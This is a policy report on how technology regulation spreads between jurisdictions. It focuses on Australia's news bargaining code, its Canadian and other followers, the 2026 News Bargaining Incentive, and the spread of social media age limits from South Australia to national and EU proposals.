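# Whether technology rules from small jurisdictions spread to larger ones

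## How a rule passes from one jurisdiction to another

In 2024 Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, a state of fewer than two million people, proposed barring children under 14 from social media. By the end of that year the Australian parliament had passed a national law with a limit of 16. In September 2026 the European Commission, which drafts legislation for the 27 countries of the European Union, also proposed age limits. This sequence raises the questions of whether the earlier steps helped cause the later ones and how often technology rules spread from small jurisdictions to much larger ones.

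Small and middle-sized jurisdictions have often legislated on technology first. The German state of Hesse passed a data protection law in 1970, and Australia was the first country to make platforms bargain with publishers over payment for news. A government that legislates first is a pioneer, and one that later models a law on the pioneer's is a follower. Followers matter to global platforms because a rule that is only a nuisance in one modest market can lead them to change their product if Europe or the United States adopts it.

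### Diffusion, by law and by practice

Political scientists call this process policy diffusion. In a 2024 digest for the Center for the Study of Federalism, Andrew Karch gives the usual definition, which is that diffusion occurs when the existence of a policy in one state influences the likelihood that another will adopt it. This includes cases where the likelihood falls, such as when the first state's law goes badly and its neighbours drop their own bills.

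A rule can spread by law, when other governments enact something similar, or by practice, when companies follow it where it isn't required. *The "Canberra Effect"* (Howell, 2026) describes both routes, drawing on the work of Anu Bradford, the Columbia law professor who coined the term "Brussels Effect" for the EU's power to set rules worldwide. Governments copy European rules, and firms that have rebuilt a product for Europe often find it too costly to keep a second version for other markets. Bradford ties the effect to the size of the European market, among other conditions.

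Australia is in a weaker position on the second route. Its law requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from creating or keeping accounts, with fines of up to A$50 million. A platform can do that for Australian users without changing anything for teenagers elsewhere. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Is There a ‘Canberra Effect’ From the Social Media Ban?* acknowledges that global companies can still easily separate their Australian operations from the rest. It nonetheless finds a limited version of the Brussels Effect in the platforms' work to enforce age restrictions. But platforms that do this work for Australian users are only complying with Australian law. A rule on a product that is so easy to separate by country will hardly spread unless other jurisdictions pass similar laws.

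### Four mechanisms

Karch describes three ways in which one government's choice can affect another's. The first is learning, in which officials watch another government's experiment and adopt it if it works. The EU did some of this when a panel of experts advising the Commission's president examined Australia's minimum age in April 2026, four months after the rule took effect (European Commission, *Second meeting of Special Panel to advise President von der Leyen*, 2026). Besides learning whether a policy works, politicians learn whether it wins votes.

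Competition for money and for businesses that can relocate can lead one jurisdiction to copy another's rule. Karch gives the example of the state lottery, which spread in America partly because legislators saw residents crossing the border to buy tickets. In technology, American states match one another's tax breaks for data centres. Competition can also keep a rule from spreading, if legislators fear that the businesses it burdens will move.

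Governments also imitate each other, adopting a policy because a jurisdiction they regard as similar has it, whether or not it has worked there. Howell observed in February 2026 that a member's bill in New Zealand strongly echoed the Australian age limit. The Australian rule was then two months old and had produced few results to learn from.

Scholars who compare countries also count coercion as a way rules spread. Karch leaves it out of an account of American states, which have little power to coerce one another. Canada withdrew its tax on digital services in 2025 after the United States broke off trade talks over it. Coercion mostly comes from larger jurisdictions, so it seldom spreads a rule from a small jurisdiction to a larger one. It does help explain why some rules stop spreading or are withdrawn.

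A jurisdiction can imitate another's rule immediately, but it has to wait for results to learn from it. Karch finds that popular, uncomplicated policies tend to spread fast because legislators want the electoral credit, and warns that when policies spread through competition or imitation, bad ideas may spread while good ones lose out. An age limit is about as simple as a technology rule can be, so its fast adoption is poor evidence that it works.

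### What "small" means

Whether a jurisdiction counts as small depends on the market it is compared with. Australia's economy is sizeable, with annual output that the European Union puts at €1.7 trillion. Dunleavy and Halupka (2024), in *Australia shows how states can regulate platform corporations*, call it a medium-sized state and a "technology taker", a country that uses technology made elsewhere. The figures below are rounded and for 2024, with output in US dollars at market exchange rates.

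| Jurisdiction | Population (millions) | Annual output (US$ trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 27 | 1.8 |
| South Korea | 52 | 1.9 |
| Canada | 41 | 2.2 |
| United Kingdom | 69 | 3.6 |
| California | 39 | 4.1 |
| European Union | 450 | 19.4 |
| United States | 340 | 29.2 |

Whether a jurisdiction counts as small depends on which jurisdiction might adopt its rule. California has a bigger economy than the United Kingdom, but it is the smaller jurisdiction when the US federal government considers adopting a Californian rule. The EU's economy is much bigger than Australia's but about a third smaller than that of the United States, so a US federal law modelled on an EU law would also count as upward diffusion.

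A country's economic output is only a rough guide to what a platform stands to lose there. Revenue would be a better one, but Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, include Australia in an Asia-Pacific total in their global accounts. The American economy is roughly sixteen times the size of Australia's.

### A ladder of adoption

People who disagree about whether a rule has spread are often counting different things. A rule can reach any of six stages in another country: politicians cite the foreign law in debate, someone with the power to do so proposes a similar one, a legislature enacts it, it comes into force, a regulator enforces it against companies that ignore it, and the behaviour it targets changes.

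Age limits for social media provide examples of nearly every stage in a rule's passage between jurisdictions. ABC News' *EU chief proposes bloc-wide social media ban for kids under 13* (2026) reports that when the Commission announced its plan, Manfred Weber, who leads the largest group in the European Parliament, urged the EU to also follow Australia on a right to switch off social media algorithms. That idea is at the earliest stage. The European Parliament's non-binding resolution of November 2025 is slightly further along. According to the Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*, the resolution calls for a minimum age of 16, with access from 13 if parents consent, but the Parliament cannot propose the law itself.

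The European Commission has proposed the EU KIDS Act, which was still a draft in early December 2026. Marsh (2026) criticised it that month as rushed and weakly assessed in *The EU KIDS Act Shows What's Wrong with Europe's Tech Policymaking*. Member states and the European Parliament have yet to agree to it, which ABC News warned could take years.

Some bans are overturned or delayed. France passed a ban for under-15s, but its Constitutional Council struck it down in August 2026. Malaysia postponed its ban from June 2026 to January 2027 after companies declined to comply (Perrino, *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals*, 2026). Gabon has introduced a ban for under-16s but gives companies until February 2027 to comply in full (CEPA, *Mapping the Spread of Child Safety Rules*, 2026).

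A jurisdiction can adopt a rule that has yet to work where it began. Perrino cites research by Australia's online safety regulator and a study in the *British Medical Journal*, both of which found that more than 80% of under-16s were still using social media accounts in the first few months of the country's ban.

Published counts of "followers" differ mostly because they use different thresholds for how far a country must have gone to be included. In spring 2026 the International Center for Law & Economics' *Social Media Bans and the Problem of One-Size-Fits-All Policy* cited at least 42 countries considering, proposing or implementing some form of age restriction. By October Perrino counted more than 60 "formally exploring" one. The news agency AFP has a stricter count, which includes only countries that have taken steps. In July it had more than 20, five of them with restrictions in force,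 according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Growing list of countries move to ban social media for children*. In September it again had more than 20, but seven now had measures "already in place or set to be implemented", according to Ayobami's *Countries move to ban social media for children* (2026). Perrino also counts seven, but only includes countries that have implemented a ban, and lists eleven that have passed or implemented one. In February Howell looked for direct clones of the Australian law and found none, even among the proposals.

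So an honest writer could have put the number of countries at sixty or at seven in the same month. Even the strict lists need checking. Perrino's list of eleven includes Egypt, where CEPA's map, updated three weeks earlier, shows only an announced plan to draft legislation. It also includes Australia, the country whose influence is being measured, and China, which has restricted minors' access in stages since 2019 and so did not get the idea from Australia.

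### Copying or common cause

A government that passes a law similar to an earlier one elsewhere may not have copied it. Max Weber gave the example of people in a crowd who all open their umbrellas when it starts to rain. They are responding to the rain rather than imitating each other. Distinguishing diffusion from a common cause like this is the attribution problem, and most claims about pioneers fail because they don't solve it.

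Countries had reasons to restrict teenagers' access to social media that did not depend on Australia's example. Jonathan Haidt's bestseller *The Anxious Generation* proposed an age limit of 16 in 2024, and legislators in many countries read it or heard about it. *Tracking Efforts To Restrict Or Ban Teens from Social Media* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) attributes the surge of proposals to worry over adolescent mental health, heightened by the scandal over Grok, a chatbot that produced sexual deepfakes of minors.

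The EU proposal also has more than one possible model. The ODI's *Bye-bye Brussels Effect. Hello, Beijing Effect!* counts the Australian law, China's limits on gaming by minors, and American lawsuits against Meta as precedents. Reuters' *EU Commission proposes under-13s social media ban* (2026) reports that the plan follows similar moves in Australia, Britain, China, India, Turkey and several EU countries.

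The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* gives a different reason, that a single age across the Union would replace diverging national rules that obstruct the common market. Some of the diverging national plans took Australia as a reference point (Howell names Denmark, France, Italy and Spain), so Australia may still have influenced the Commission indirectly, through the member states.

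Four kinds of evidence help to separate copying from coincidence. The strongest is borrowed text, especially when the follower repeats an odd definition or an arbitrary threshold. New Zealand's bill comes close to passing this test. The KIDS Act does not, because it would bar under-13s and allow older children only supervised "mini accounts" until 15, whereas Australia has a single minimum age of 16. The test can miss real diffusion because, as Karch points out, followers often rework what they borrow. It can also suggest that one state copied another when neither did. Organisations such as the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group, give the same model bill to legislators across the country, so two states with identical wording may both have got it from the same organisation.

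Official citations are easier to find but are weaker evidence. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the high-profile event*, given during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said she was "inspired by Australia's example" and praised what determined "middle powers" can do. Six months later, in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Australian Parliament*, she called that example "one for us all" and said several member states were looking to follow it. But guests tend to compliment their hosts, and in Copenhagen in May 2026 she described Denmark as "taking the lead" in *Keynote address by President von der Leyen at the European Summit*. The expert panel's agenda is better evidence than any of the speeches because it shows the Australian rule entering the work of preparing the European one.

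Contact between officials shows that one government had a chance to influence another, but not that the other acted on what it heard. Agence Europe's *Ursula von der Leyen reaffirms European objective of setting an age limit* reports that Australia organised the UN event, and The Nightly's *Prime Minister Anthony Albanese welcomes EU following Australia’s under-16s social media ban* reports that foreign leaders repeatedly asked Albanese, the Australian prime minister, how the policy would work. Governments that regulate first have reasons to promote their own rules, if only to avoid facing the companies alone.

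Timing is most useful for ruling out claims of influence. Many American states restricted minors' use of social media before Australia did, so Howell concludes that Australia lags most American initiatives. The order of events is consistent with Australian influence on the EU, but the intervals make it hard to argue that the EU learned from Australia's results. Von der Leyen promised an expert panel in September 2025, three months before the Australian limit took effect. The Commission published its proposal a year after that promise, weeks after Australian data had shown widespread circumvention. Australia probably moved the subject up the European agenda and made an age limit look politically survivable, but the evidence that it shaped the proposal's contents is much weaker.

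### Choosing the cases

A list of famous successes can't show whether rules tend to spread from small jurisdictions to larger ones, because some smaller place will usually turn out to have had a large jurisdiction's rule earlier. The Australian Institute of International Affairs, for instance, lists Australia's online safety commissioner of 2015 and its Online Safety Act and news bargaining code of 2021, and says that others have since replicated many such initiatives. This gives no information about the Australian firsts that nobody adopted.

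Each of the seven cases below instead starts with the first law and follows what happened next. They cover payment for news, a minimum age for social media, age checks in American states, data protection, taxes on digital services, the EU's AI Act and the AI laws of American states. Data protection rules spread about as far as rules can. The United States threatened tariffs over the digital taxes, and Canada dropped its tax. The two AI cases are unfinished, and larger governments may still reject or override the rules.

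Some bias remains because each of these laws was prominent enough for foreign governments to discuss and for companies to fight, while a small jurisdiction's law that no one abroad noticed leaves almost nothing to study. The share of the seven that spread is therefore not an estimate of how often such laws spread in general. Statistical studies that follow every possible adopter, including those that never act, come closer to measuring that rate.

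## Making platforms pay for news: Australia, Canada and after

When Australia introduced its News Media Bargaining Code in 2021, European governments had already spent eight years trying to make search engines pay publishers, using copyright law instead of competition law. Australian politicians nonetheless describe the code as a world first. Henderson (2026), an opposition senator whose coalition wrote the code, did so again in August 2026 in *News Media Bargaining (Administration) Bill 2026, second reading debate*.

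### Germany, Spain and the European right

In 2013 Germany passed a law requiring search engines and news aggregators to get a licence from press publishers to show anything longer than very short extracts of their articles. Google asked publishers to license their extracts for free. Axel Springer, one of the country's largest newspaper publishers, refused for several of its sites in the autumn of 2014. Within two weeks it reported that visits to them had fallen by about 40% from Google's search results and about 80% from Google News, and it granted Google the free licence. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled the law unenforceable because Germany had failed to notify the European Commission of the draft.

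In 2014, Spain passed a law that made payment a right publishers could not waive, so that they could not give in one at a time. Google closed Google News in Spain that December. Susan Athey, Markus Mobius and Jeno Pal used browsing records to measure the effect in *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption* (2021). People who had relied on the service read about 20% less news after it closed and viewed about 10% fewer pages on publishers' own sites, with the losses concentrated among small publishers. Google News returned to Spain in 2022, after the country changed its law to fit a new European rule.

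Article 15 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive gives publishers across the Union control for two years over how platforms use their articles online, but exempts links and very short extracts. Germany's failed law had thus spread to the EU before Australia legislated. Article 15 has the same weakness as the German law, because publishers that need Google's traffic can't risk refusing permission. When France applied it, Google again asked for free licences, and in April 2020 the French competition authority ordered the company to negotiate in good faith. The authority fined Google €500 million the next year for not doing so.

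A French regulator had forced one platform to bargain ten months before Australia passed its law. Australia's law was still the first statute under which a government could make any large platform bargain and have arbitrators set the price if the talks failed.

### How the Australian code works

The code has no effect until the Treasurer, Australia's finance minister, designates a platform company and the services it will cover. The Treasurer must consider whether the company has a significant bargaining advantage over Australian news businesses and, under a late amendment, whether it already contributes enough to Australian journalism through payment deals.

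A designated platform would have to warn publishers of algorithm changes likely to significantly affect their traffic, and it could not penalise a publisher for taking part in the scheme. It would also have to bargain in good faith with any registered news business that asked. To register, a business must earn more than A$150,000 a year and meet tests of content, audience and professional standards. If the two sides could not agree on payment, they would go to mediation and then arbitration.

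In *Parliament passes News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code*, communications minister Fletcher (2021) calls the code's process a "fair and balanced arbitration process". Unusually, each side submits a single figure, and the arbitrators must normally choose one of the two. American baseball has long settled salary disputes this way.

Suppose the arbitrators privately think a publisher's news is worth A$10 million a year to the platform, and that they will choose the closer offer. The publisher asks for A$18 million and the platform offers A$6 million. The platform's offer is closer, so it pays A$6 million. If the publisher had asked for A$13 million, it would have won and received more than twice as much. If the platform had expected that request, it could have offered A$8 million and won. Both sides therefore have a reason to move towards the figure they expect the arbitrators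 to have in mind, and once their offers are close they may as well settle. This incentive is weaker when neither side can guess that figure, as in 2021, when nobody had ever arbitrated the price of news on a platform.

### Facebook's block and the deals that followed

On 18 February 2021, while the bill was before the Senate, Facebook stopped Australians from viewing or sharing news on its service. It also blanked the pages of health departments, emergency services and charities. Facebook restored news about a week later, after the government agreed to amend the bill, as the News Media Coalition's *Australia leads in forcing big tech to help fund the news sector* (2026) recounts.

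The amendments gave platforms a month's notice of any designation and added the mediation stage. The most important one required the Treasurer to consider existing deals, so a platform could stay outside the code by paying enough publishers voluntarily. The Hindu reported that the law passed easily once Facebook and Google had made deals with news organisations to avoid its mandatory rules.

No Treasurer has designated a platform, so the bargaining duty and the arbitration, in force since 2021, have never applied to anyone. The money came from companies that wanted to avoid designation. Henderson puts the number of agreements at more than 30, reportedly worth around A$250 million a year. *Making Platforms Pay for News* (Kushniryk, 2026), a survey of the Australian, Canadian and European schemes, gives a figure of over A$200 million. The contracts are confidential, so both figures are estimates.

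At least some of the money paid for journalism. The ABC, the public broadcaster, used its share to hire about 60 reporters in regional Australia. But the platforms chose whom to pay, and Facebook declined to deal with SBS, the other public broadcaster, or with The Conversation, a site that publishes articles by academics.

In March 2024 Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced that it would not renew its Australian deals. This did not breach the code, which binds only designated platforms, although Henderson told the Senate that Meta had broken the law. The government could have designated Meta, but the code applies only to services that carry news, so Meta could have escaped it by removing news again. Henderson cites a remedy favoured by Rod Sims, who chaired the competition regulator when it designed the code, which was for Parliament to deem Meta to be carrying news whether it was or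 not. By 2024 Meta's threat to remove news was much more credible than in 2021, because it had already done so in Canada.

### Canada's version

Canada is the clearest case of a country following the Australian code. *Canada's News Bargaining Code* (Crabbe-Field and Sivarajah, 2025), a history of the law from McGill University, describes the Australian code as a "beacon of hope" for Canadian publishers and reports that Canada "followed in Australia's footsteps" with a bill in 2022. The bill became the Online News Act in June 2023. Canada's economy is about a fifth larger than Australia's, so this narrowly counts as a rule spreading to a larger jurisdiction.

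The Act keeps the core of the Australian design, including the final-offer arbitration, and changes much of what surrounds it.

| | Australia's code (2021) | Canada's Act (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms covered | Those the Treasurer designates | Any search or social media service above set thresholds for global revenue and Canadian users |
| Uses of news covered | Reproducing, extracting or linking | Reproducing, or giving access by any means, including links |
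| How a platform avoids arbitration | Persuades the Treasurer not to designate it | Earns an exemption by making deals that meet criteria in the Act |
| If talks fail | Mediation, then final-offer arbitration | Mediation, then final-offer arbitration |
| Ranking of news | Platform gives notice of significant algorithm changes | Platform may not give undue preference or discriminate |
| Publishers | Revenue above A$150,000, plus tests of content, audience and standards | Generally outlets with at least two journalists, with specific provision for Indigenous news |
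| Disclosure | Deals stay confidential | An independent auditor reports their total value each year |

The most important difference was the government's discretion over which platforms the law covered. The Australian government could end its dispute with Facebook by promising to hold back its power to designate platforms, which it never had to use. The Canadian government had given up that discretion in favour of clear rules, so a platform above the thresholds had to qualify for an exemption, face arbitration or stop carrying news.

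Canadian officials told Crabbe-Field and Sivarajah that the risk of a trade dispute with the United States also influenced their decision to ban undue preference instead of adopting Australia's rule on algorithm changes. Google objected to that ban too, arguing that it would prevent the company from ranking trustworthy sources above poor ones, but the ban survived with amendments.

On 1 August 2023 Meta, which had made clear from the start that it would not negotiate, began removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada. Google threatened to do the same but used the threat to bargain. It objected to uncapped liability and to negotiating with hundreds of publishers, and it won on both points. In November 2023 the government agreed that Google could meet its obligations by paying C$100 million a year, indexed to inflation, to a single collective that would distribute the money. The government's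 draft regulations had implied about C$172 million. Crabbe-Field and Sivarajah conclude that Canada had in effect ended up with a fund instead of a bargaining law.

The difference between the companies is probably due to their products. Meta can easily remove news from Facebook in one country, and most users there still have their friends' posts to read. Google's search engine would be worse without news, and its rivals would still return it.

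### What the Canadian block did

The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group at McGill and the University of Toronto, measured the first year of Meta's news block in Canada in *Old News, New Reality* (2024). Canadian outlets lost 85% of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram. Activity on other platforms did not make up for the loss, so their total social media engagement fell by 43%. About 30% of the local outlets previously active on social media had stopped posting. The Observatory estimated that Canadians saw 11 million fewer news items a day on Facebook and Instagram. Only 22% of those surveyed knew about the ban.

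These figures compare engagement in one year with the year before. They do not measure revenue, so they do not show how much money publishers lost. They suggest that most of the readership lost on social media did not move elsewhere. Crabbe-Field and Sivarajah found that small and minority-language publishers were hurt most. Many large, established publishers welcomed the Google settlement, but they lost exclusive contracts they had held with the platforms.

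The Canadian and Australian dollars are worth about the same, so Canada's stricter law brings in roughly half of what the Australian deals were worth at their height. But the payments follow published rules, and Google can't choose which outlets to favour. The regulations allot at most 7% to the public broadcaster CBC and 30% to other broadcasters, leaving the rest for newspapers and online outlets.

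The Act was still operating in mid-2026. In October 2024 the broadcasting regulator exempted Google from bargaining for five years, on condition that it make the annual payment. Kushniryk reported in July 2026 that Google's payments and Meta's block were both continuing. Mark Carney, who became prime minister in 2025, did not rule out repeal when reporters asked in August of that year. Canadians have kept sharing news on Meta's services despite the block, and Crabbe-Field and Sivarajah describe an investigation into whether this could bring Meta back under the Act.

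### The other would-be followers

California's economy is more than twice the size of Australia's, and in June 2023 its lower house passed a bill that would have made platforms pay publishers. The following spring, Google tested removing links to Californian news sites. In August 2024 the bill's author dropped it in return for an agreement under which Google and the state would put nearly US$250 million over five years into journalism and an AI programme. In 2025 the state cut its first contribution from US$30 million to US$10 million. Crabbe-Field and Sivarajah point out that Google entered the agreement voluntarily and could probably leave it just as easily.

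The US Congress has considered the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, which would let publishers bargain jointly with platforms without breaking antitrust law. Senate committees approved versions in 2022 and 2023, but the full Senate voted on neither. A House member had introduced the first version in 2018, before Australia had a code, so the basic idea is American. The sponsors added final-offer arbitration only in 2022, so they may have borrowed that clause from Australia.

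The European Union did not follow either. In February 2021, members of the European Parliament told the *Financial Times* that they wanted Australian-style arbitration in the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which were then under discussion. Neither law, as passed, makes platforms pay for news.

The United Kingdom went further than any other large economy except Canada. Its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act of 2024 lets the competition authority designate a powerful firm, require fair terms for those who deal with it and, as a last resort, choose between two final offers on price. This resembles Australia's sequence of designation, bargaining and arbitration, though the British law covers far more than news. The authority designated Google's search business in October 2025. Its first proposals for publishers, in January 2026, concerned their control over how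 Google's AI features use their articles and did not include payment.

Brazil's lower house postponed a vote on a broad platform bill in May 2023 after Google had campaigned against it on its home page. Legislators moved the section on payment for news into a separate bill, which stalled. Indonesia issued a presidential regulation in February 2024 that requires platforms to support journalism through measures such as licences and revenue sharing. The regulation sets no price, and Meta said it understood that it would not have to pay for articles that publishers chose to post.

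South Africa used a competition inquiry to seek payment for news from platforms. Its provisional report of February 2025 proposed that Google pay publishers up to R500 million a year and raised the possibility of a levy on platforms that refused to cooperate. By the final report that November, Google had agreed to a package worth R688 million, about US$40 million, over five years.

New Zealand's bill is the closest to a direct copy of Australia's law, but New Zealand is much smaller than Australia, so the bill would not be upward diffusion even if it passed. A Labour government introduced it in 2023, and the National-led government that followed decided to add ministerial designation, as in Australia. Google threatened to stop linking to New Zealand news, and the government paused the bill. The New Zealand Parliament's *Fair Digital News Bargaining Bill* (2026) still listed it at the second-reading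 stage three years after its introduction.

In most of these places, Google offered money before a law could force it to pay, and politicians accepted. Publishers in California and South Africa received something they might not have had without the Australian and Canadian examples, but neither place now has a law that others could copy. Counting statutes therefore misses some of Australia's influence on what Google pays, and it also exaggerates how many governments have been willing to force the company to pay.

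### The News Bargaining Incentive

After Meta refused to renew its deals with publishers, Australia needed a rule that platforms could not avoid by dropping news. The government announced the News Bargaining Incentive in December 2024, and Parliament passed it on 20 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*, describes it as a price on refusing to negotiate. Large platforms owe a charge on their Australian advertising revenue whether or not they carry news, and they can reduce the charge by making deals with publishers.

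The rate of Australia's news bargaining charge is 2.75%. Many reports published on the day, including SBS News' *Australia's new media bargaining laws put pressure on tech platforms* (2026), gave it as 2.5%, the figure in the bill as introduced. *Australia's Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026), a critique by CCIA, a trade association for American technology companies, traces the rise from 2.25% in the draft to 2.5% and then, through a last-minute amendment, to 2.75%. Over the same months, the government narrowed the charge from all of a platform's Australian revenue to its advertising revenue. Daniel Mulino, the assistant treasurer, said in an interview (Treasury Ministers, 2026) that the aim was to reach the part of the business that uses news.

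The charge falls on corporate groups with more than A$250 million of such revenue and either a social media service with over 5 million monthly Australian users or a search service with over 10 million. Meta, Google, TikTok and Microsoft's LinkedIn are expected to qualify. KPMG's *Australia* (2026), a summary by the accounting firm, sets out how the offsets work:

- Every dollar a platform spends on deals with small and medium-sized publishers cancels two dollars of the charge, and every dollar spent with larger ones cancels A$1.50.
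- No single publisher can account for more than a quarter of the charge.
- The platform must make deals with at least eight publishing groups to receive any offset at all.

A platform with A$1 billion of relevant advertising revenue would be charged A$27.5 million. A deal with one publisher can offset at most a quarter of that, or A$6.875 million. To reach that limit, the deal would have to be worth about A$4.6 million with a large publisher or A$3.4 million with a small one. The mixed case below assumes that the platform reaches the limit with three large publishers and offsets the remaining quarter through deals with five small ones.

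| What the platform does | Spending on deals (A$ millions) | Charge still owed (A$ millions) | Total cost (A$ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no deals | 0 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Deals with eight or more large publishers | 18.3 | 0 | 18.3 |
| Deals with three large and five small publishers | 17.2 | 0 | 17.2 |
| Deals with eight or more small publishers | 13.75 | 0 | 13.75 |
| Spends A$18.3 million on only seven large publishers | 18.3 | 27.5 | 45.8 |

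Mulino said in another Treasury Ministers (2026) transcript that a platform refusing to make deals would pay "50 per cent more", which matches the gap between the first two rows. The real gap may be wider, because companies can usually deduct ordinary business payments, but the charge is not deductible from corporate income tax, according to the Australian Taxation Office's *News bargaining incentive*.

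Publishers as a group would receive more if the platforms refused, because the government passes on everything it collects. According to Julie Eisenberg of the University of Technology Sydney (2026), ten per cent of the money will go in equal parts to Australian Associated Press, the national news agency, and to grants for very small outlets. Registered publishers will share the rest based on how many editorial staff they employ, with extra weight for small and regional publishers and those serving diverse communities. A publisher with many reporters but little bargaining power would receive more from this formula than from private negotiation. The law does not stop a publisher from receiving money from both.

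The government forecast that the scheme would bring publishers A$200 million to A$250 million a year. An earlier UTS newsletter (2026) reported that News Corp and Nine, two of the largest publishers, questioned that forecast after the August changes. Henderson objected that even A$250 million would only match the value of the 2021 deals, and credited opposition pressure for the final increase in the rate.

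It is uncertain whether the platforms will choose deals, partly because of what other governments might do next. Scott Purcell, a co-founder of the Australian publication Man of Many, predicted that no technology company would trade "a global precedent for a discount here", according to the Public Interest Journalism Initiative (PIJI). If he is right, a platform may prefer to pay the full charge in Australia, because signing eight contracts would help establish a price for news that publishers elsewhere could quote. But paying the charge would also set a precedent, by showing that a government can collect the money.

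In the months after Australia's law passed, there was little sign that any other government had begun to copy it. THISDAY's *Australia Passes Law to Levy Tech Giants as Nigerian Media Awaits FG* (2026) links the law to Nigerian publishers' campaign for payment, but Nigeria's president has ordered a competition inquiry instead. In *Australia passes law to levy tech giants*, a report for a tax research institute, Fahey (2026) identifies the use of a tax-like charge to influence private bargaining as the model's notable feature. The idea of funding news through a levy was not new. In June 2024, six months before Australia announced its scheme, California's Senate passed a bill to tax large platforms' advertising business and spend the proceeds on journalism, but the bill went no further. Governments thinking of following Australia also have to consider the American response, since the White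 House called the draft law "foreign extortion", according to AdNews' *News Bargaining Incentive passes parliament* (2026).

### Why AI companies are outside it

The law's definition of a search service leaves out companies such as OpenAI. JWS's *Changes to Australia's news media bargaining laws* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the definition excludes services that rely solely or primarily on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. A search engine that uses such a model only to summarise its results is still covered, so Google still owes the charge on advertising beside its AI summaries. It is less clear whether the law covers a chatbot that searches the web before it answers, because KPMG describes the exclusion as applying to services that answer without an internet search, which is narrower than JWS's reading.

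The exclusion of AI companies was deliberate. The Next Web's *Australia unveils a 2.25% levy on Meta, Google, and TikTok's local revenues* (2026) reported that it was already in the April draft, and it remained after the August changes. One likely reason is that the government was dealing with AI separately, through copyright. In October 2025 it refused to let AI developers train on Australian works without permission and asked an expert group to examine paid licensing. The charge also suits AI companies poorly because it is a share of advertising revenue, and many chatbots earn most of their money from subscriptions. And the scheme was meant to repair a code written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, for a dispute between publishers and two advertising companies.

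*Australian laws to make tech companies pay for news will help* (Park, 2026) lists the omission of generative AI among critics' objections to the charge. Crabbe-Field and Sivarajah had already argued that any future bargaining law must cover generative AI, because the dispute over payment would move from platforms to chatbots. As Australians ask chatbots about the news instead of using search engines, the advertising revenue on which the charge depends may shrink, and publishers will have to rely on copyright law to be paid for the chatbots' answers.

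## A minimum age for social media: from South Australia to the European Union

Governments were much quicker to follow Australia on children's social media accounts than on payment for news. The age limit had already spread from a state government to the national parliament before it spread abroad.

### From a book to a national law

Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, argues in *The Anxious Generation* (March 2024) that smartphones and social media caused a "great rewiring of childhood" in the early 2010s and a rise in adolescent anxiety and depression. Other researchers dispute how much of that rise social media explains. Malinauskas has said that his wife read the book and told him to do something about it. In May 2024 he asked Robert French, a former chief justice of Australia's High Court, to work out how a state could keep children under 14 off social media.

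French reported in September and attached a draft bill. It barred children under 14, required a parent's consent at 14 and 15, and made platforms responsible for compliance instead of families. Florida had enacted a law with the same two thresholds that March. The match suggests that South Australia was itself following a model, though it does not prove copying.

National politicians were already competing over the idea. *The policy cycle propelled social media age restrictions* (2026), an article in The Policymaker by Terry Flew of the University of Sydney, describes the sequence of events. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, and the state premiers backed a national limit in May 2024 without agreeing on an age. In June the opposition leader, Peter Dutton, promised a limit of 16 within 100 days of winning office. News Corp's Australian newspapers were campaigning for the same age. They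 had started two months after Meta announced that it would stop paying them for news. In September Albanese said that his government would legislate and would draw on French's work. In November the national and state leaders settled on 16, having raised the age by two years and dropped parental consent.

Parliament passed the Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act on 29 November 2024, eight days after the government introduced it. A parliamentary committee that had spent months studying social media had just published its report, which did not recommend a ban. The Senate's inquiry into the bill received more than 15,000 submissions in 24 hours, most of them opposed. Flew suggests that governments facing companies with this much lobbying power tend to respond "swiftly or not at all". The Act left the hard questions, such as which services it would cover and how they would check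 ages, to be settled in the year before it took effect on 10 December 2025.

### What the Act requires and what it leaves alone

The Act applies to a service if a significant purpose of it is to enable social interaction between users, and if users can link to or interact with one another and post material. Ministerial rules exempt messaging, online games, and services for education or health. When the limit took effect, the regulator listed ten restricted platforms: Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Snapchat, X, YouTube, Reddit, Twitch and Kick. The government had promised to exempt YouTube but dropped that promise in July 2025.

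These platforms must take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from having accounts. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, explained in guidance that this means finding and closing children's existing accounts, stopping them from opening new ones, and giving adults a way to appeal when a platform misjudges their age. Asking for a date of birth is not enough. Platforms can choose their method of age assurance (checking or estimating a user's age), but they cannot make a government identity document the only option.

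Most platforms start by inferring age from a user's activity and ask for more evidence only when the result is doubtful. They often then estimate age from a video selfie. These estimates are often wrong by a year or more, which hardly matters for a 30-year-old but makes it easy for a 15-year-old to pass as old enough. A government trial of the technology found in August 2025 that platforms could check ages without sacrificing privacy, but that no single method was sufficient.

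The Act sets no penalties for children or parents. A 12-year-old can watch YouTube without logging in, use a parent's account, or talk to strangers in an exempt game. The Act also has no rules on the design of feeds or notifications, so users who turn 16 get access to the same product as before. Parents cannot consent on a child's behalf, so a family that disagrees with the limit has no lawful way to give a 15-year-old an account in the child's own name.

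Reddit and two teenagers have challenged the Act, arguing that it breaches the freedom of political communication that the High Court has found implied in Australia's constitution. The court heard the challenges in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026).

### What happened in the first months

The best early figures come from the regulator, which surveyed children aged 10 to 15 shortly before and after the limit took effect. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) reports that 52.4% had an account on at least one restricted platform in November and December 2025. In March and April 2026, 42.1% of the 803 children in the follow-up did, but 81.5% had used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks.

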